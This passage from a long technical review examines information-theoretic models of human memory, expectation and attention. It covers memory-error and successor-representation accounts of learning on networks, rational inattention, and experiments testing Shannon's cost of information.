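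| Unlimited | 0 | 0.72 | 0% | Never | Never |

When β is 2.20, 87.5% of the person's memories are of A. After B occurs, the formula gives remembering A a weight of 0.875 × e^(−2.20), or 0.097, and remembering B a weight of 0.125. The person therefore wrongly remembers A 44% of the time, so errors tend towards the common event, A. The first quarter of a bit of information halves the error rate, and eliminating the remaining errors takes nearly twice as much information.

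### What to keep about the past

For expectation, x is the past and the error is whatever the person can no longer predict about the next event. The distortion d(x,z) is the KL divergence between the true distribution of the next event given x and the distribution the person expects in state z. This version of the problem is known as the information bottleneck.

In the modular network, one possible code is to remember only which cluster the present event belongs to. This is better than remembering the exact event, or nothing at all, if avoiding one bit of surprise is worth between about 1.3 and 3.6 bits of memory. A person who remembers only the cluster gives each interior node a probability of 0.20, each boundary node 0.15, and each of the two nodes just outside the cluster 0.05. They would also slow down at cluster boundaries, even though they never confuse the order of events.

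### Precision where it pays

Experiments on visual working memory test how people divide limited precision among several items. In a typical task, participants briefly see a few coloured shapes and then report the colour of one, and their errors grow with the number of shapes. The psychologist Chris R. Sims and colleagues model this memory as a channel that works as well as its capacity allows. Van den Berg and Ma (2018) write in *A resource-rational theory of set size effects in human visual working memory* that this model explains how precision depends on the variety of the stimuli, and why errors do not follow a normal distribution. Early versions of the model assumed a fixed total capacity, which makes precision per item inversely proportional to the number of items, but this prediction often does not match the data.

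Van den Berg and Ma let the total vary. For each item, they minimise

p × expected cost of errors + λJ

where J is the precision of the memory, p is the probability that the experimenter will ask about the item, and λ is the cost weight. If errors cost as much as their variance, roughly 1/J, the best precision is √(p/λ). Going from one item to four reduces p from 1 to 1/4, so precision per item halves instead of falling to a quarter, and total precision doubles. The model fitted nine experiments well, including three in which some items were more likely to be tested than others. It also implies that people should sometimes not store an unlikely item at all.

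The model's cost is proportional to precision, on the reasoning that more precise memories need more neural firing, so it is not strictly a channel model. If cost were instead proportional to the number of bits, and the remembered values were normally distributed, the best precision would be proportional to p, and each of four items would get a quarter of the precision of an item remembered alone. A theory with a cost per bit can therefore make precision inversely proportional to the number of items without assuming a fixed capacity.

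All these codes assume that the person already knows which values are common, but learning this also takes resources. In *Efficient sampling and noisy decisions* (Heng, Woodford and Polania, 2020), participants judged which of two displays contained more items. The researchers modelled the perception of each number as a limited set of noisy "high" or "low" votes. Participants adapted to the range of numbers in the experiment, but they did so as expected of someone who also limits the resources used to learn how often each number occurs.

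### Habits as compressed choices

The same mathematics applies when the output is an action. In the formulation of Ortega and Braun, which Lindig-León, Kaur and Braun (2022), in *From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced choice task*, apply to classification, a person maximises average usefulness U minus a charge for making actions depend on the situation:

E[U(x,a)] − (1/β) I(X;A), which gives p(a|x) ∝ p(a)e^(βU(x,a))

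If every action is equally common overall, this is the softmax rule, a standard formula for noisy choice in which better options are more likely but never certain. If some actions are more common, the factor p(a) makes them more likely to be chosen even in situations where they are wrong, a tendency psychologists call perseveration. Lai and Gershman call the general idea policy compression, because a policy is a rule for choosing actions and a compressed one distinguishes fewer situations.

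Suppose A and B in the earlier example are situations, each with one correct action worth 1 point. At a β of 2.20, a plain softmax chooser makes mistakes 10% of the time in both situations. Someone with the optimal compressed policy makes mistakes 1.6% of the time in A and 44% of the time in B, usually by repeating the action that suits A. Both are wrong 10% of the time overall, but the softmax policy uses 0.36 bits and the compressed policy only 0.25, so perseveration reduces the information needed for a given error rate. Perseveration alone is weak evidence for policy compression, though, because a habit that simply grows with repetition would look similar.

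A person with less capacity should also attend to fewer clues. Lindig-León and colleagues asked 16 people to sort panels of symbols into two classes using three features. With five seconds to answer, participants weighed several features, and with one second they relied mostly on one. *Suboptimal human decision-making reflects an efficient information bottleneck on inference* (Parker, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that in many common tasks, a person who uses limited information as well as possible behaves exactly like an ideal observer whose final choices are noisy. In those tasks, researchers cannot tell from choices alone whether the belief was imprecise or the response was random.

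### Forecasts from an imprecise memory

Economists know the channel idea as rational inattention, which Christopher Sims set out in 2003. In his theory, people take in only a limited number of bits about the world, so they respond too little to what happens, but they remember their own past thoughts perfectly. *Optimally Imprecise Memory and Biased Forecasts* (Azeredo da Silveira, Sung and Woodford, 2020) reverses these assumptions. Its forecaster sees the present clearly but can carry only limited information from one moment to the next.

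In the simplest case, the forecaster sees a series of independent numbers that vary around a fixed but unknown mean. The only thing worth remembering is the current estimate of that mean, since it contains everything the past reveals about future numbers. When a new number y arrives, the forecaster updates the remembered estimate m:

new estimate = m + γ(y − m)

The weight γ is larger when memory is less certain. The forecaster then stores the new estimate, but the stored version is noisy and closer to the average expected before any data arrived. With b bits of memory, the stored version keeps a fraction 1 − 2^(−2b) of the estimate's distance from that average, before the noise is added.

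Suppose the forecaster has one bit per step, and the variance of its initial belief about the mean and the variance of the numbers are both 1. The fraction kept is then 0.75. Storing an estimate with an error variance of v raises the variance to 0.25 + 0.75v, and the next observation lowers it again. These effects balance when v is 1/3, which makes γ also 1/3. The latest number then has a weight of 1/3, the one before it 1/6, and the one before that 1/12. The weights keep halving for earlier numbers, and the initial belief permanently keeps the remaining third.

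However long the series is, this forecaster is never more certain of the mean than someone with perfect memory who has seen two numbers. The forecaster always moves a third of the way towards the latest number, which someone who knew the mean would ignore, and so permanently overreacts to recent news. Because memory also adds random noise, two forecasters who have seen the same numbers typically disagree, here by about 0.4 of the numbers' standard deviation.

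The model addresses an old objection by the economist John Muth, who asked why people would keep making biased forecasts when experience should expose the bias. In the model, the evidence that would correct the forecaster never builds up. Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues also cite Hogarth and Einhorn's finding that recent evidence has an especially large influence when people revise their answer after each item rather than answering once at the end. The model predicts no such bias when someone can see all the numbers at once.

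When a model penalizes each bit instead of setting a fixed limit, a small change in the penalty can greatly change the best policy. For example, if the initial variance of the mean is ten times that of the numbers, a slight increase in the penalty can change the best policy from keeping a fairly useful memory to keeping none at all.

Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues compared the model with an experiment by Afrouzi and colleagues, whose participants forecast series with different degrees of persistence. An unusually high value tends to be followed by other high values in a highly persistent series, but doesn't help predict the next value in a series with no persistence. Participants treated the series as more persistent than they were, and exaggerated most when true persistence was low. The model predicts this because a mistaken mean matters little when the latest value is a good forecast.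 In the one-bit example, the true persistence is 0, but the forecasts imply a persistence of 0.33.

The researchers fitted the model's two parameters, memory capacity and initial uncertainty, to one-step-ahead forecasts at six levels of persistence. The same values then successfully predicted forecasts two, five and ten steps ahead, which were outside the fitted data. This success is limited evidence for the memory mechanism, because once people's estimate of the mean moves too much with the latest value, the errors at longer horizons follow by arithmetic, whatever caused the movement. The data also could not separate the two parameters, since a lower memory capacity with less initial uncertainty fitted as well as a higher capacity with more.

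### An experiment on when complexity pays

Bits measure how much information a memory holds, but not how much work it takes to use it. In *The complexity dividend*, Tavoni, Doi and colleagues (2019) counted that work directly and tested whether people use demanding strategies only when these improve accuracy a lot. Participants saw the number on a card and guessed the number of the deck it came from. Deck numbers clustered around 2,500, and the cards in a deck varied around its number. The deck sometimes changed without warning.

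The researchers compared strategies by the average number of arithmetic and memory operations that each guess required:

| Strategy | Guess | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The card just seen | 0 |
| Prior | Always 2,500 | 2 |
| Memoryless | A fixed mixture of the card and 2,500 | 8 |
| Delta rule | The last guess, moved a fixed fraction towards the card | 9 |
| Sliding window | Mainly an average of the last few cards | 20 or more |
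| Two delta rules | A fast and a slow rule, reweighted after each card | 129 |
| Full Bayesian | Every possible time of the last change, weighted by its probability | Grows with each card |

In simulations, each extra operation improved accuracy by less than the one before, and the shortfall from Bayesian accuracy fell roughly as a power of the number of operations. Simple strategies came within 10% of the Bayesian error except when deck changes were rare and the cards moderately noisy. One card is enough to identify the deck if the cards barely vary, and old cards are little help in identifying the present deck if the cards vary enormously or the deck changes almost every time. Earlier experiments had used rare changes and moderate noise, which may be why their participants used fairly complex strategies.

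Tavoni and colleagues recruited 169 people online and gave each three blocks of 400 trials. For 85 participants, the chance of a deck change was always 10%, while the noise (the spread of cards within a deck relative to the spread of decks) was 0.01, 0.8 or 4. For the other 84, the noise was always 1 and the chance of a change was 8%, 38% or 80%. Each block began with 40 practice trials that showed the right answer. After that, participants learned only how their error compared with that of a weak competitor and a strong one. Icons showed the noise and the rate of change, so participants, unlike those in the lightning task, did not have to work out how stable the decks were.

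The researchers used each person's guesses to estimate how much weight that person gave each of the latest 15 cards, separately for different times since the last deck change. They then counted how many recent cards made up 80% of that weight. The largest count in a block measured the load on working memory. The variance of the counts measured adaptivity, meaning how far people lengthened or shortened their memory as a deck continued.

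Adaptivity was higher at moderate noise than at low noise (p < 0.0001) or high noise (p = 0.003), and higher when changes were rare than in either of the other conditions (p < 0.0001 for both). Memory load was lowest when the cards were least noisy, and it fell as deck changes became more frequent (p < 0.0001 for each comparison). These differences were all in the predicted direction but generally smaller than in the simulations. The researchers suggest that participants mixed strategies and that their guesses were noisier than the models'.

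People adjusted how they used the past, but this does not show that they were saving effort. An ideal observer with unlimited resources would also rely on the latest card when noise is tiny, and would make little use of old cards when the deck keeps changing. Simple strategies do well in those conditions because the best complex strategy behaves much like them. Better evidence would be people choosing a simple strategy even when a complex one is slightly more accurate.

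## Tests between memory slips, forecasts and associations

After enough experience, memory slips, long-range forecasts and fading traces all lead to the same formula for the internal estimate Â, so they predict the same slowing at cluster boundaries. Kahn and colleagues note that studies of the successor representation have mostly examined well-trained behaviour, so they cannot show how people learn this representation. Better evidence could come from trial-by-trial changes in expectation, direct measurements of memory, or comparisons between people of different ages. Comparing fitted models can still rule out theories that lead to a different formula.

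### Counting longer transitions

Lynn and colleagues compared their memory-error model with three models in which people keep accurate, separate counts of transitions. The first-order model predicts reaction times from one-step counts, the second-order model adds two-step counts, and the third-order model adds three-step counts, each with its own coefficient. In 358 random-walk sequences from 286 people, the memory-error model had a smaller average prediction error than any of these, although the third-order model has one more parameter. It also had the lowest average Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that penalizes extra parameters and is lower for better models.

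Lynn and colleagues also point out that reaction times depend much more steeply on Â than on any of the separate counts. The slope is 735 ms for Â, against at most 135 ms in the third-order model. But Â gives one-step transitions a weight of only 0.26 when β is 0.30. A slope of 735 ms on Â therefore corresponds to about 190 ms on one-step probabilities, 140 ms on two-step and 105 ms on three-step. Most of the contrast comes from the scale of Â, so the smaller prediction error is better evidence.

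At β = 0.30, 41% of the weight in the formula falls on transitions of more than three steps, which the third-order model leaves out. The comparison suggests that people's expectations also depend on these longer transitions. It does not favour memory slips over eligibility traces, because a learner with a matching trace would get the same score.

The results differed for Hamiltonian walks, in which no stimulus repeats. The memory-error model again had a lower BIC than the second- and third-order models, but the first-order model had the lowest. Lynn and colleagues suggest that people may concentrate on one-step transitions during these walks. The amount of data may also matter, since each person responded to only 120 stimuli in Hamiltonian walks, compared with about 910 usable trials in random walks. With the usual form of the BIC, an extra parameter must reduce the squared error by about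 4% to lower the BIC with 120 trials, but by only 0.7% with 910.

This exception complicates the case for the memory-error model because Hamiltonian walks control recency better than random walks do. If longer transitions help least where recency is best controlled, the model's advantage elsewhere may come partly from recency effects that the regression failed to remove.

### Looking for the slips

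Lynn and colleagues accepted that good fits could not distinguish their account from the successor representation, or from a Bayesian learner who suspects that each event depends on more than the one before it. So they tried to measure memory slips directly with an n-back task, in which people see a series of items and judge whether each one matches the item n places earlier. The 150 participants saw random sequences drawn from five letters and completed 100 trials each of 1-back, 2-back and 3-back. Whenever someone reported a match, the researchers measured the lag, which is the distance between the letter's last appearance and the correct position. For example, if a person doing the 2-back task reported a match for a G that had last appeared five places earlier, the lag was 3.

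Lags became roughly exponentially less frequent as they grew longer, out to a lag of ten. The fitted β was 0.32, close to the average of 0.30 from reaction times. Both the preprint and the published paper give the uncertainty as 0.01 in a figure caption and 0.1 in the main text. The smaller value is more plausible, since the participants made about 45,000 judgements.

The agreement between the two values is less impressive than it looks, because the analysis counts every reported match, including correct ones and guesses. Suppose each letter has a one in five chance of appearing at any position, and someone reports matches at random. The lag will be 0 in 20% of these reports, 1 in 16% and 2 in 12.8%. Random guessing therefore already produces an exponential curve, with a β of ln(5/4), or about 0.22. Correct answers all have a lag of 0, so they make the fitted curve steeper.

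For example, a person might detect 84% of real matches and also report a match on 10% of the other trials, regardless of when the letter last appeared. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the frequencies at lags 0 to 10 would then give a β of 0.32, even though this person never mistakes one position for another. The published exponential therefore cannot establish that people make the slips in the model.

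A better analysis would divide the reported matches at each lag by the number of trials with that lag. Guessing would give the same rate at every lag above 0, whereas confusion about order would give more false alarms at short lags. Some n-back tasks deliberately include near misses, called lures. The 2-back task in *The (In)significance of Executive Functions for the Trait of Self-Control* used symbols that reappeared one place too early or too late. A high rate of false alarms to lures could still be ambiguous, because a recently seen item may simply feel familiar.

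The 1-back condition matches the memory-error model most closely, because learning a transition requires recalling the event just before. Under the model, people with β = 0.30 should recall the wrong event 74% of the time. People who can usually name the previous letter don't fit this prediction, unless the errors that affect learning come from a less deliberate kind of memory. Participants in the reaction-time task were not told to remember anything, so the two tasks may well involve different processes, although people's β values in them were weakly correlated.

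### Seven models of familiarity

Benjamin and colleagues compared seven models with their listeners' choices between short sequences of sounds. Five of the models are formulas, and two are simulated networks of neurons.

| Model | What makes a transition familiar | Fit to listeners' choices |
|---|---|---|
| One-step probabilities | How often the second sound directly follows the first | Weakest of the formulas |
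| Two-step probabilities | How often the second sound comes two steps after the first | About the same |
| Communicability | Transitions of all lengths, with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/6, 1/24 and so on | Better |
| Memory-error formula | Transitions of all lengths, with exponential weights | Joint best of the formulas |
| Hitting time | A short average walk from the first sound to the second | Joint best of the formulas |
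| Simulated hippocampus | Similar activity in response to the two sounds | Good |
| Hebbian learning with decay | Activity from the first sound that lingers until the second | Slightly better than the simulated hippocampus |

The memory-error formula had a correlation of 0.81 with the choices, or 0.77 on average when the researchers repeatedly resampled the participants. The choices of two resampled groups correlated at 0.84 on average, which is roughly the most that any model could achieve with such noisy data. The formula still predicted choices better than communicability when the researchers kept only the kinds of transition on which the two disagree most. This comparison counts against any theory in which expectations depend only on one-step or two-step transitions, and against weights that fall as fast as those in communicability.

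The correlations are based on at most twelve averages from the second session, for four kinds of transition in three networks. None of the models could explain the first-session choices of people who heard syllables.

The data also constrain β only weakly. Benjamin and colleagues used a value of 0.06, which they attribute to Lynn and colleagues, whose published average is 0.30. Their own best fit was 0.049, but the correlation was almost equally high for any β between 0.0001 and 0.1. Over that range, the average slip grows from about 10 steps to 10,000 as β falls. The fit hardly changes because lowering an already low β shrinks all the differences in much the same proportion, and a correlation doesn't depend on their overall size.

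The Hebbian network reproduces the formula almost perfectly, so it matches the listeners' choices equally well. Benjamin and colleagues left out the successor representation because its predictions are identical. Their study is therefore good evidence for a family of formulas, but it cannot show which process produces the estimates.

### Learning from one trial to the next

Kahn and colleagues looked for the step-by-step differences between bootstrapping and eligibility traces in reaction times from 173 walks on the modular network, 185 on the lattice and 177 on random networks. Lynn and colleagues analysed the same numbers of walks on each network type, so both sets of results apparently come from largely the same data and are not independent.

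The researchers ran each learning rule on the exact sequence a person saw and fitted its predictions to the last 1,000 of the 1,500 reaction times. The first 500 trials only gave the simulated learner time to form expectations. Even after those trials, the expectations of a learner that keeps updating rise and fall with recent events, and different rules predict different fluctuations.

Kahn and colleagues were surprised to find that a model that tracked only how recently each stimulus had appeared fitted better than a learned successor representation alone. The successor model already included adjustments for the time since a stimulus last appeared and how often it had appeared in the last ten trials. They conclude that these adjustments were not flexible enough. Their conclusion strengthens the worry about earlier analyses, including those of Lynn and colleagues, that adjusted for recency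 in a similar way.

The best model combined both kinds of learning. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for how much better some models fitted than others, measured as the average gain in log likelihood per person. A gain of 1 means that a person's reaction times are about 2.7 times as probable under the better model as under the other.

| Comparison | Modular | Lattice | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
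| Recency alone, over successor alone | 5.91 to 8.46 | 8.98 to 11.81 | 7.35 to 9.72 |
| Recency and successor, over recency alone | 1.45 to 2.56 | 1.51 to 2.23 | 1.50 to 2.54 |
| Recency and successor, over recency and one-step learning | 0.50 to 1.54 | 0.18 to 0.47 | 0.39 to 0.89 |
| Recency and successor with λ_T free, over λ_T fixed at 1 | 0.14 to 0.55 | 0.15 to 0.31 | 0.14 to 0.46 |

Recency and one-step learning are therefore insufficient, even in combination. But once a model includes recency, longer transitions improve the fit very little for any one person. In the lattice, the average gain over one-step learning is about 0.3 in natural log probability, which makes a typical person's data only 1.4 times as probable. The evidence is strong only because these small gains add up across many people.

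Estimates of the trace parameter λ_T were 0.75 for the modular network, 0.64 for the lattice and 0.79 for the random networks. These are closer to 1 (pure traces) than to 0 (pure bootstrapping), the value most earlier work had assumed. Setting λ_T to 1 made the fit significantly worse, so bootstrapping may contribute too. Kahn and colleagues are cautious about this because a different rule based only on traces might fit better. They also tried a learner that counts one-step transitions and calculates longer forecasts from them, but it explained nothing further about reaction times.

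### A direct test for traces

The researchers also tested for traces without fitting a learning model, by searching the data for sequences of the form S, X, T, S, T, where each letter stands for a different stimulus. The first three events let a trace learner link S to T, so the final T should be less surprising. The comparison sequences began with two other stimuli in place of S and X, so T had appeared equally recently but not two steps after S. People responded to the final T 30 ms faster in the original sequences than in the comparison sequences (p < 0.004).

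One possible problem is that the first kind of sequence requires S, X and T to be all linked to one another, while the comparison sequences do not. Under every account, well-trained people expect a link more strongly when it belongs to such a triangle, regardless of the last few trials. With β = 0.30, the memory-error formula gives a bias of only about 4 or 5 ms in the modular network and the lattice, so this probably explains little of the 30 ms.

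A similar test for bootstrapping compared B, T, S, B, S, T with X, T, S, B, S, T. In the first sequence, a bootstrapping learner comes to expect T after B, then passes some of that expectation back to S when B follows S. The difference was 3.5 ms and far from significant. But this test had about 15,500 observations, compared with 94,000 for the trace test, and could not rule out an effect as large as 30 ms.

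These results favour traces over bootstrapping. They do not count against memory slips, which would also strengthen the link from S to T, or against forecasts, which people could learn through traces.

Evidence from reward learning suggests that people can use both eligibility traces and bootstrapping. *One-shot learning and behavioral eligibility traces in sequential decision making* reports evidence that people use eligibility traces to learn a series of choices from a single reward, but Kahn and colleagues report clearer signs of bootstrapping in neural data from another reward-learning task. The brain may therefore learn about rewards and about sequences of stimuli in different ways.

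### Associations that outlast the sequence

To test for an effect of clusters beyond recency, Kahn and colleagues compared responses to the first and second stimuli after the sequence entered a new cluster. They estimated the effect of recency separately for each delay instead of assuming it was linear. Responses to the second stimulus were still about 3% faster (p = 0.02), as expected if people had learned which stimuli belong together.

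Recordings from single neurons provide separate evidence of lasting associations. In *Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience* (2024), Tacikowski, Kalender and colleagues studied 17 people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Participants did an unrelated task while seeing six images in an order that followed a simple network. Some neurons in the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex responded most to one image at first, then gradually responded more to the images linked to it.

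These responses persisted after the images went back to an order that did not follow the network, so recent repetition is an unlikely explanation. The pattern across neurons closely resembled a successor representation, in which images that tend to occur close together in time have similar representations. But memory slips and Hebbian traces would create the same pattern. The recordings therefore show that the brain stores relations between events, and where it stores them, but not how it learns them.

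### Children, adolescents and adults

If recency and relational learning are separate processes, they may develop at different ages. Nussenbaum, Kahn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Developmental Change in Structure Learning Reflects a Shift From Recency-Based to Relational Prediction* with 106 people aged 8 to 22. Participants saw 600 pictures of planets in an order set by a random walk on the modular network, and judged whether a faint pattern on each planet was vertical or horizontal. The orientation was random, so expecting a particular planet could not help people predict which key to press, though it could help them see the pattern sooner.

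All age groups responded faster to planets they had seen recently. After the researchers adjusted for this, the overall difference in reaction time between steps within a cluster and steps from one cluster to another was not significant (p = 0.069). The evidence for relational learning in this task comes mainly from Kahn and colleagues' combined model. In that model, the influence of the successor representation on reaction times grew with age (p < 0.001), while the influence of recency did not change significantly (p = 0.127). Older participants thus seem to add relational prediction to recency, although the paper's title might suggest that they replace one with the other.

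The discount factor γ also rose with age (p < 0.001), so older participants' forecasts reached further ahead. This is the only result here for which the memory-slip and forecasting explanations predict different outcomes. Nussenbaum and colleagues note that working memory improves over these years. If the blurring came from memory failures, children should mix up events that are further apart, which would give them a higher discount factor than adults. The observed increase with age fits better with a growing ability to forecast.

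However, γ is hard to estimate for someone whose reaction times barely depend on the successor representation, as was true of many younger participants. The persistence of the traces, λ_T, did not change significantly with age. The researchers also had to exclude 28 of the 55 children who finished, mostly for missed or wrong responses, so the remaining children may not be typical.

Later tasks gave only weak support for the model's measure of relational learning. When participants pressed a key each time they thought they had entered a new "galaxy", older participants' key presses matched the true clusters more closely. Children's key presses depended on how recently they had seen a planet but were not significantly sensitive to the clusters. But participants with a stronger successor effect in the first task were not significantly better at finding the boundaries. When participants arranged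 the planets on a map, their accuracy did not depend on age or the strength of this effect.

### Experiments that could decide

To separate memory slips from traces, an experimenter would need to know what a person remembered at the moment of learning. Suppose L and then M have occurred, and N is about to appear. The experimenter could occasionally pause before N to ask which stimulus came last, and later measure how quickly the person responds to N after L and after M. If the person wrongly answers L, the memory-error model predicts that seeing N will strengthen the link from L to N and leave the link from M to N unchanged. A trace learner should strengthen both links, and the one from M more, whatever the person answered. The question might disturb learning, so the experiment would also need pauses with an unrelated question.

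A better test for bootstrapping would arrange the key sequences deliberately rather than leave them to chance. People could first learn that Y leads to Z. Much later, they would see X lead to Y several times, but the sequence would then go elsewhere, so Z would not appear. Traces and ordinary slips should create almost no link from X to Z, because the two never occur close together. A bootstrapping learner should come to expect Z after X, because each step from X to Y passes back to X what the learner already expects after Y. The sequence could then jump from X to Z without warning, to test whether people respond faster to Z than to an equally recent stimulus that has never followed Y.

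## Which cost the mind pays, and whether precision responds to it

The memory-error model has an advantage over a model in which the memory trace simply fades only if precision responds to incentives and mental load. Its prediction about memory also depends on one specific choice about error and another about complexity.

### How to measure error and complexity

The model's exponential memory distribution comes from minimising βE − S, with error measured by the lag. Lynn and colleagues do not explain why recalling an event four steps too early should be four times as bad as recalling one that is one step too early. If error grew with the square of the lag, the same derivation would give P(Δt) ∝ e^(−βΔt²), which falls like one side of a bell curve. If both versions recall the right event 26% of the time, the exponential gives a 1.3% chance of recalling an event ten steps too early, and the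 bell curve gives a chance about fifty times smaller.

The model predicts cluster effects only if its measure of error treats near misses as less serious than distant ones. If every wrong event counted as an equal error, a slip would be equally likely to land on any past event. After a long walk on the modular network, every link would then have the same expected probability, and people would not slow down at cluster boundaries.

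The argument for entropy has a gap. Negative entropy is not the only measure that meets Lynn and colleagues' two requirements, rising with certainty and adding up over independent memories. A whole family of measures, named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi, also meets them. The Rényi entropy of order α is

S_α = ln[Σ P(Δt)^α] / (1 − α)

and Shannon's entropy is its limit as α approaches 1. For two independent memories, the sum in brackets is the product of the two separate sums, so its logarithm is additive whatever the value of α.

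Shannon's proof, which Lynn and colleagues cite, uses a stronger condition called grouping. If someone makes a choice in stages, the total entropy must equal the entropy of the first stage plus the average entropy of what remains. For example, three events with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 have a Shannon entropy of 1.46 bits. A person could first decide whether the first event occurred, which takes 1 bit, and half the time would then have to choose between the other two, which takes 0.92 bits, so the average total is still 1.46 bits. The Rényi entropy of order 2 violates grouping, because it is 1.36 bits for the choice as a whole but 1.42 bits in stages. Grouping might suit a mind that searches its memory step by step, but Lynn and colleagues do not argue for this condition.

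Each combination of assumptions leads to a different memory distribution:

| Error | Complexity | Chance of recalling earlier events |
|---|---|---|
| Lag | Shannon | Falls exponentially |
| Squared lag | Shannon | Falls like one side of a bell curve |
| Any wrong event counts the same | Shannon | Equal for all wrong events |
| Lag | Rényi, order 2 | Falls in a straight line to zero, about ten steps back if β is 0.30 |
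| Lag | Rényi, order 2/3 | Falls slowly at long lags, roughly as the inverse cube of the lag |

Their n-back experiment cannot settle which curve is right, because random guessing already produces an exponential in that analysis.

### Selection or storage

Another odd consequence of the entropy measure is that indiscriminate recall of the whole past counts as the least complex kind of memory, and perfect recall of the latest event as the most complex. Yet a person must store all of 1,500 events to recall any of them with equal probability, but only one to recall just the latest.

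The best reply is that the model puts a price on selecting a memory, not on storing it. If T events have occurred, the KL divergence of a memory distribution from indiscriminate recall is

D(P‖uniform) = ln T − S

The first term is the same for every memory distribution, so minimising this divergence gives the same result as minimising −S. After 1,500 events, always picking out the right one takes 10.6 bits of selection, while recall at β = 0.30 takes 7.4 bits. Storing the past events takes the same resources in both cases.

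This is a coherent reading of the model, but it assumes that recall is indiscriminate without effort. Memories might instead fade by themselves. If the availability of past events already falls by a factor of r with each step, and only departing from that default takes effort, the best memory distribution falls by a factor of r × e^(−β) per step. The value fitted to reaction times is then β − ln r. With r at 0.8, about three-quarters of a fitted value of 0.30 would come from passive fading, and the remaining quarter would reflect a balance between accuracy and effort.

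That remaining part should respond to incentives. If the whole fitted value is β and accuracy becomes twice as valuable, β should rise from 0.30 to 0.60. Correct recall would rise from 26% to 45%, and the average lag would fall from 2.9 steps to 1.2. The slowdown at cluster boundaries would be a poor test of this because it is already near its maximum, and would only fall from 35 to about 31 ms on the scale used earlier. The ring network would be a better test, since the predicted delay for a short violation would grow from 47 to about 70 ms.

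### Testing Shannon's cost with coloured balls

Economists have tested predictions of this kind in tasks that require careful looking rather than memory. In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) showed students 100 red and blue balls on a screen and asked them to choose between options whose value depended on how many were red. The students had no time limit and could have counted every ball, so their mistakes reflect how much effort they thought the answer was worth.

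One experiment tested whether people adjust their attention at all. There were either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal probability. Option A gave a 50% chance of a $20 prize in both cases. Option B was slightly better than A if there were 51 red balls and worse if there were 49. Looking closely was hardly worthwhile until the experimenters added option C, which guaranteed the prize with 49 red balls and gave nothing with 51. With C available, the 28 participants chose B 56% of the time when there were 51 red balls, up from 28% without it (p < 0.01). If people's perception is fixed and only their choices are noisy, adding an option should never make an existing one more popular. It can if C gives people a reason to look closely and they discover that B is best.

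Another experiment varied the reward for correctly judging whether there were 49 or 51 red balls. A correct answer gave a 5%, 40%, 70% or 95% chance of winning $40. Average accuracy among the 52 participants rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest. For 81% of them, the data were consistent with choosing the best information given some cost of acquiring it. This test is lenient because it mainly requires that accuracy not fall as the reward rises.

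Shannon's cost makes a much more specific prediction. When cost is proportional to mutual information, the softmax rule applies, and the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer should be proportional to the reward. An accuracy of 67% at the smaller reward means odds of about 2 to 1. With a reward nineteen times as large, the odds should have been 2¹⁹ to 1, or about half a million to 1, but they were 3 to 1.

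Averaging over people with different costs can make the response to reward look too weak, but individuals showed the same pattern. In 221 comparisons of the same person at two reward levels, accuracy rose significantly less than predicted in 66 and significantly more than predicted in 8. *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) shows that Shannon's cost fixes the elasticity of attention at one, whatever the payoffs and prior beliefs, so changing either cannot correct the prediction.

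Dean and Neligh also tested whether some distinctions are harder than others. Participants judged whether the number of red balls was above or below a cutoff near 50, and the payoff was the same however far the number was from the cutoff. Under Shannon's cost, people should make as many mistakes with 60 red balls as with 51. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, call this property invariance under compression and identify it as the key axiom of the Shannon model. The 23 participants clearly violated this axiom, because their accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points with each ball further from the cutoff.

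A prediction about prior beliefs did somewhat better. Suppose a person who starts with even odds usually looks until about 70% sure. If the experimenter announces that one answer is already 75% likely, Shannon's cost implies that this person should choose it without looking. Among the participants who clearly should have stopped looking, between a third and just under half always chose the likelier answer, depending on the announced probability. Between 3% and 14% of those who should have kept looking also always chose it. The difference is in the predicted direction, but most of those who should have stopped looking did not.

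### Costs that fit better

Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2022) introduce wider classes of cost that relax some of these restrictions. A posterior-separable cost is the average change in some measure of certainty, which need not be negative entropy. Dean and Neligh fitted a version with one additional parameter. They also fitted a cost equal to mutual information raised to a power.

For the experiment with different rewards, both versions reduced the BIC from 379 to about 55, a very large improvement. The fitted power was 4.2, so doubling the information would multiply its cost by about nineteen. The accuracies roughly fit this. When the reward was nineteen times larger, accuracy rose from 67% to 75%, which means people acquired about twice as much information about the answer (0.19 bits instead of 0.085).

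Neither change explains why people find 51 red balls harder to classify than 60. To explain this, Dean and Neligh used Hébert and Woodford's proposal that telling neighbouring states apart has an additional cost. A model needed both a steeper cost and this neighbourhood structure to fit the two experiments together. With both, the BIC was between 647 and 670, compared with 1,689 for Shannon's cost and 1,690 for the neighbourhood structure alone.

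Zhang (2025), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, studies a continuous version of the neighbourhood cost. If p(t) is the probability of choosing one option when the stimulus has strength t, the cost is the average of

p′(t)² / [p(t)(1 − p(t))]

where p′(t) is the rate at which the probability changes. Sudden changes are therefore expensive, so the best response curve is S-shaped, as in many perceptual experiments. A higher reward should make it steeper. In the task with the cutoff, Shannon's cost would instead produce a sudden jump at the cutoff.

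These results suggest another way to derive the memory-error model. Lynn and colleagues put distance in the error term, so recalling an event from long ago counts as a worse mistake. Distance could instead belong in the cost term, because neighbouring moments may be harder to tell apart. People's mistakes would then mostly be recalling moments close to the right one, even if every mistake were equally bad. The mistakes alone do not show which term is responsible.

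### Does more pay buy more precision?

The alternative to an adjustable cost is a fixed capacity. A person with a fixed capacity can redirect attention but cannot increase it, so higher pay should not improve accuracy when the task stays the same. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, developed a general test of fixed capacity. They asked whether people would have earned more at one pay level by using the information they acquired at another. If capacity is fixed, this should never happen, because people could have acquired that information at either pay level.

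In the task with 49 or 51 red balls, participants were right 67% of the time when offered a 5% chance of the prize and 71% of the time when offered a 40% chance. They could therefore have done better at the lower reward, and the data rejected fixed capacity (p < 0.01). The data also rejected fixed capacity in another ball-counting task and at all four difficulty levels of a task on identifying the most common shape (p < 0.01 in each case).

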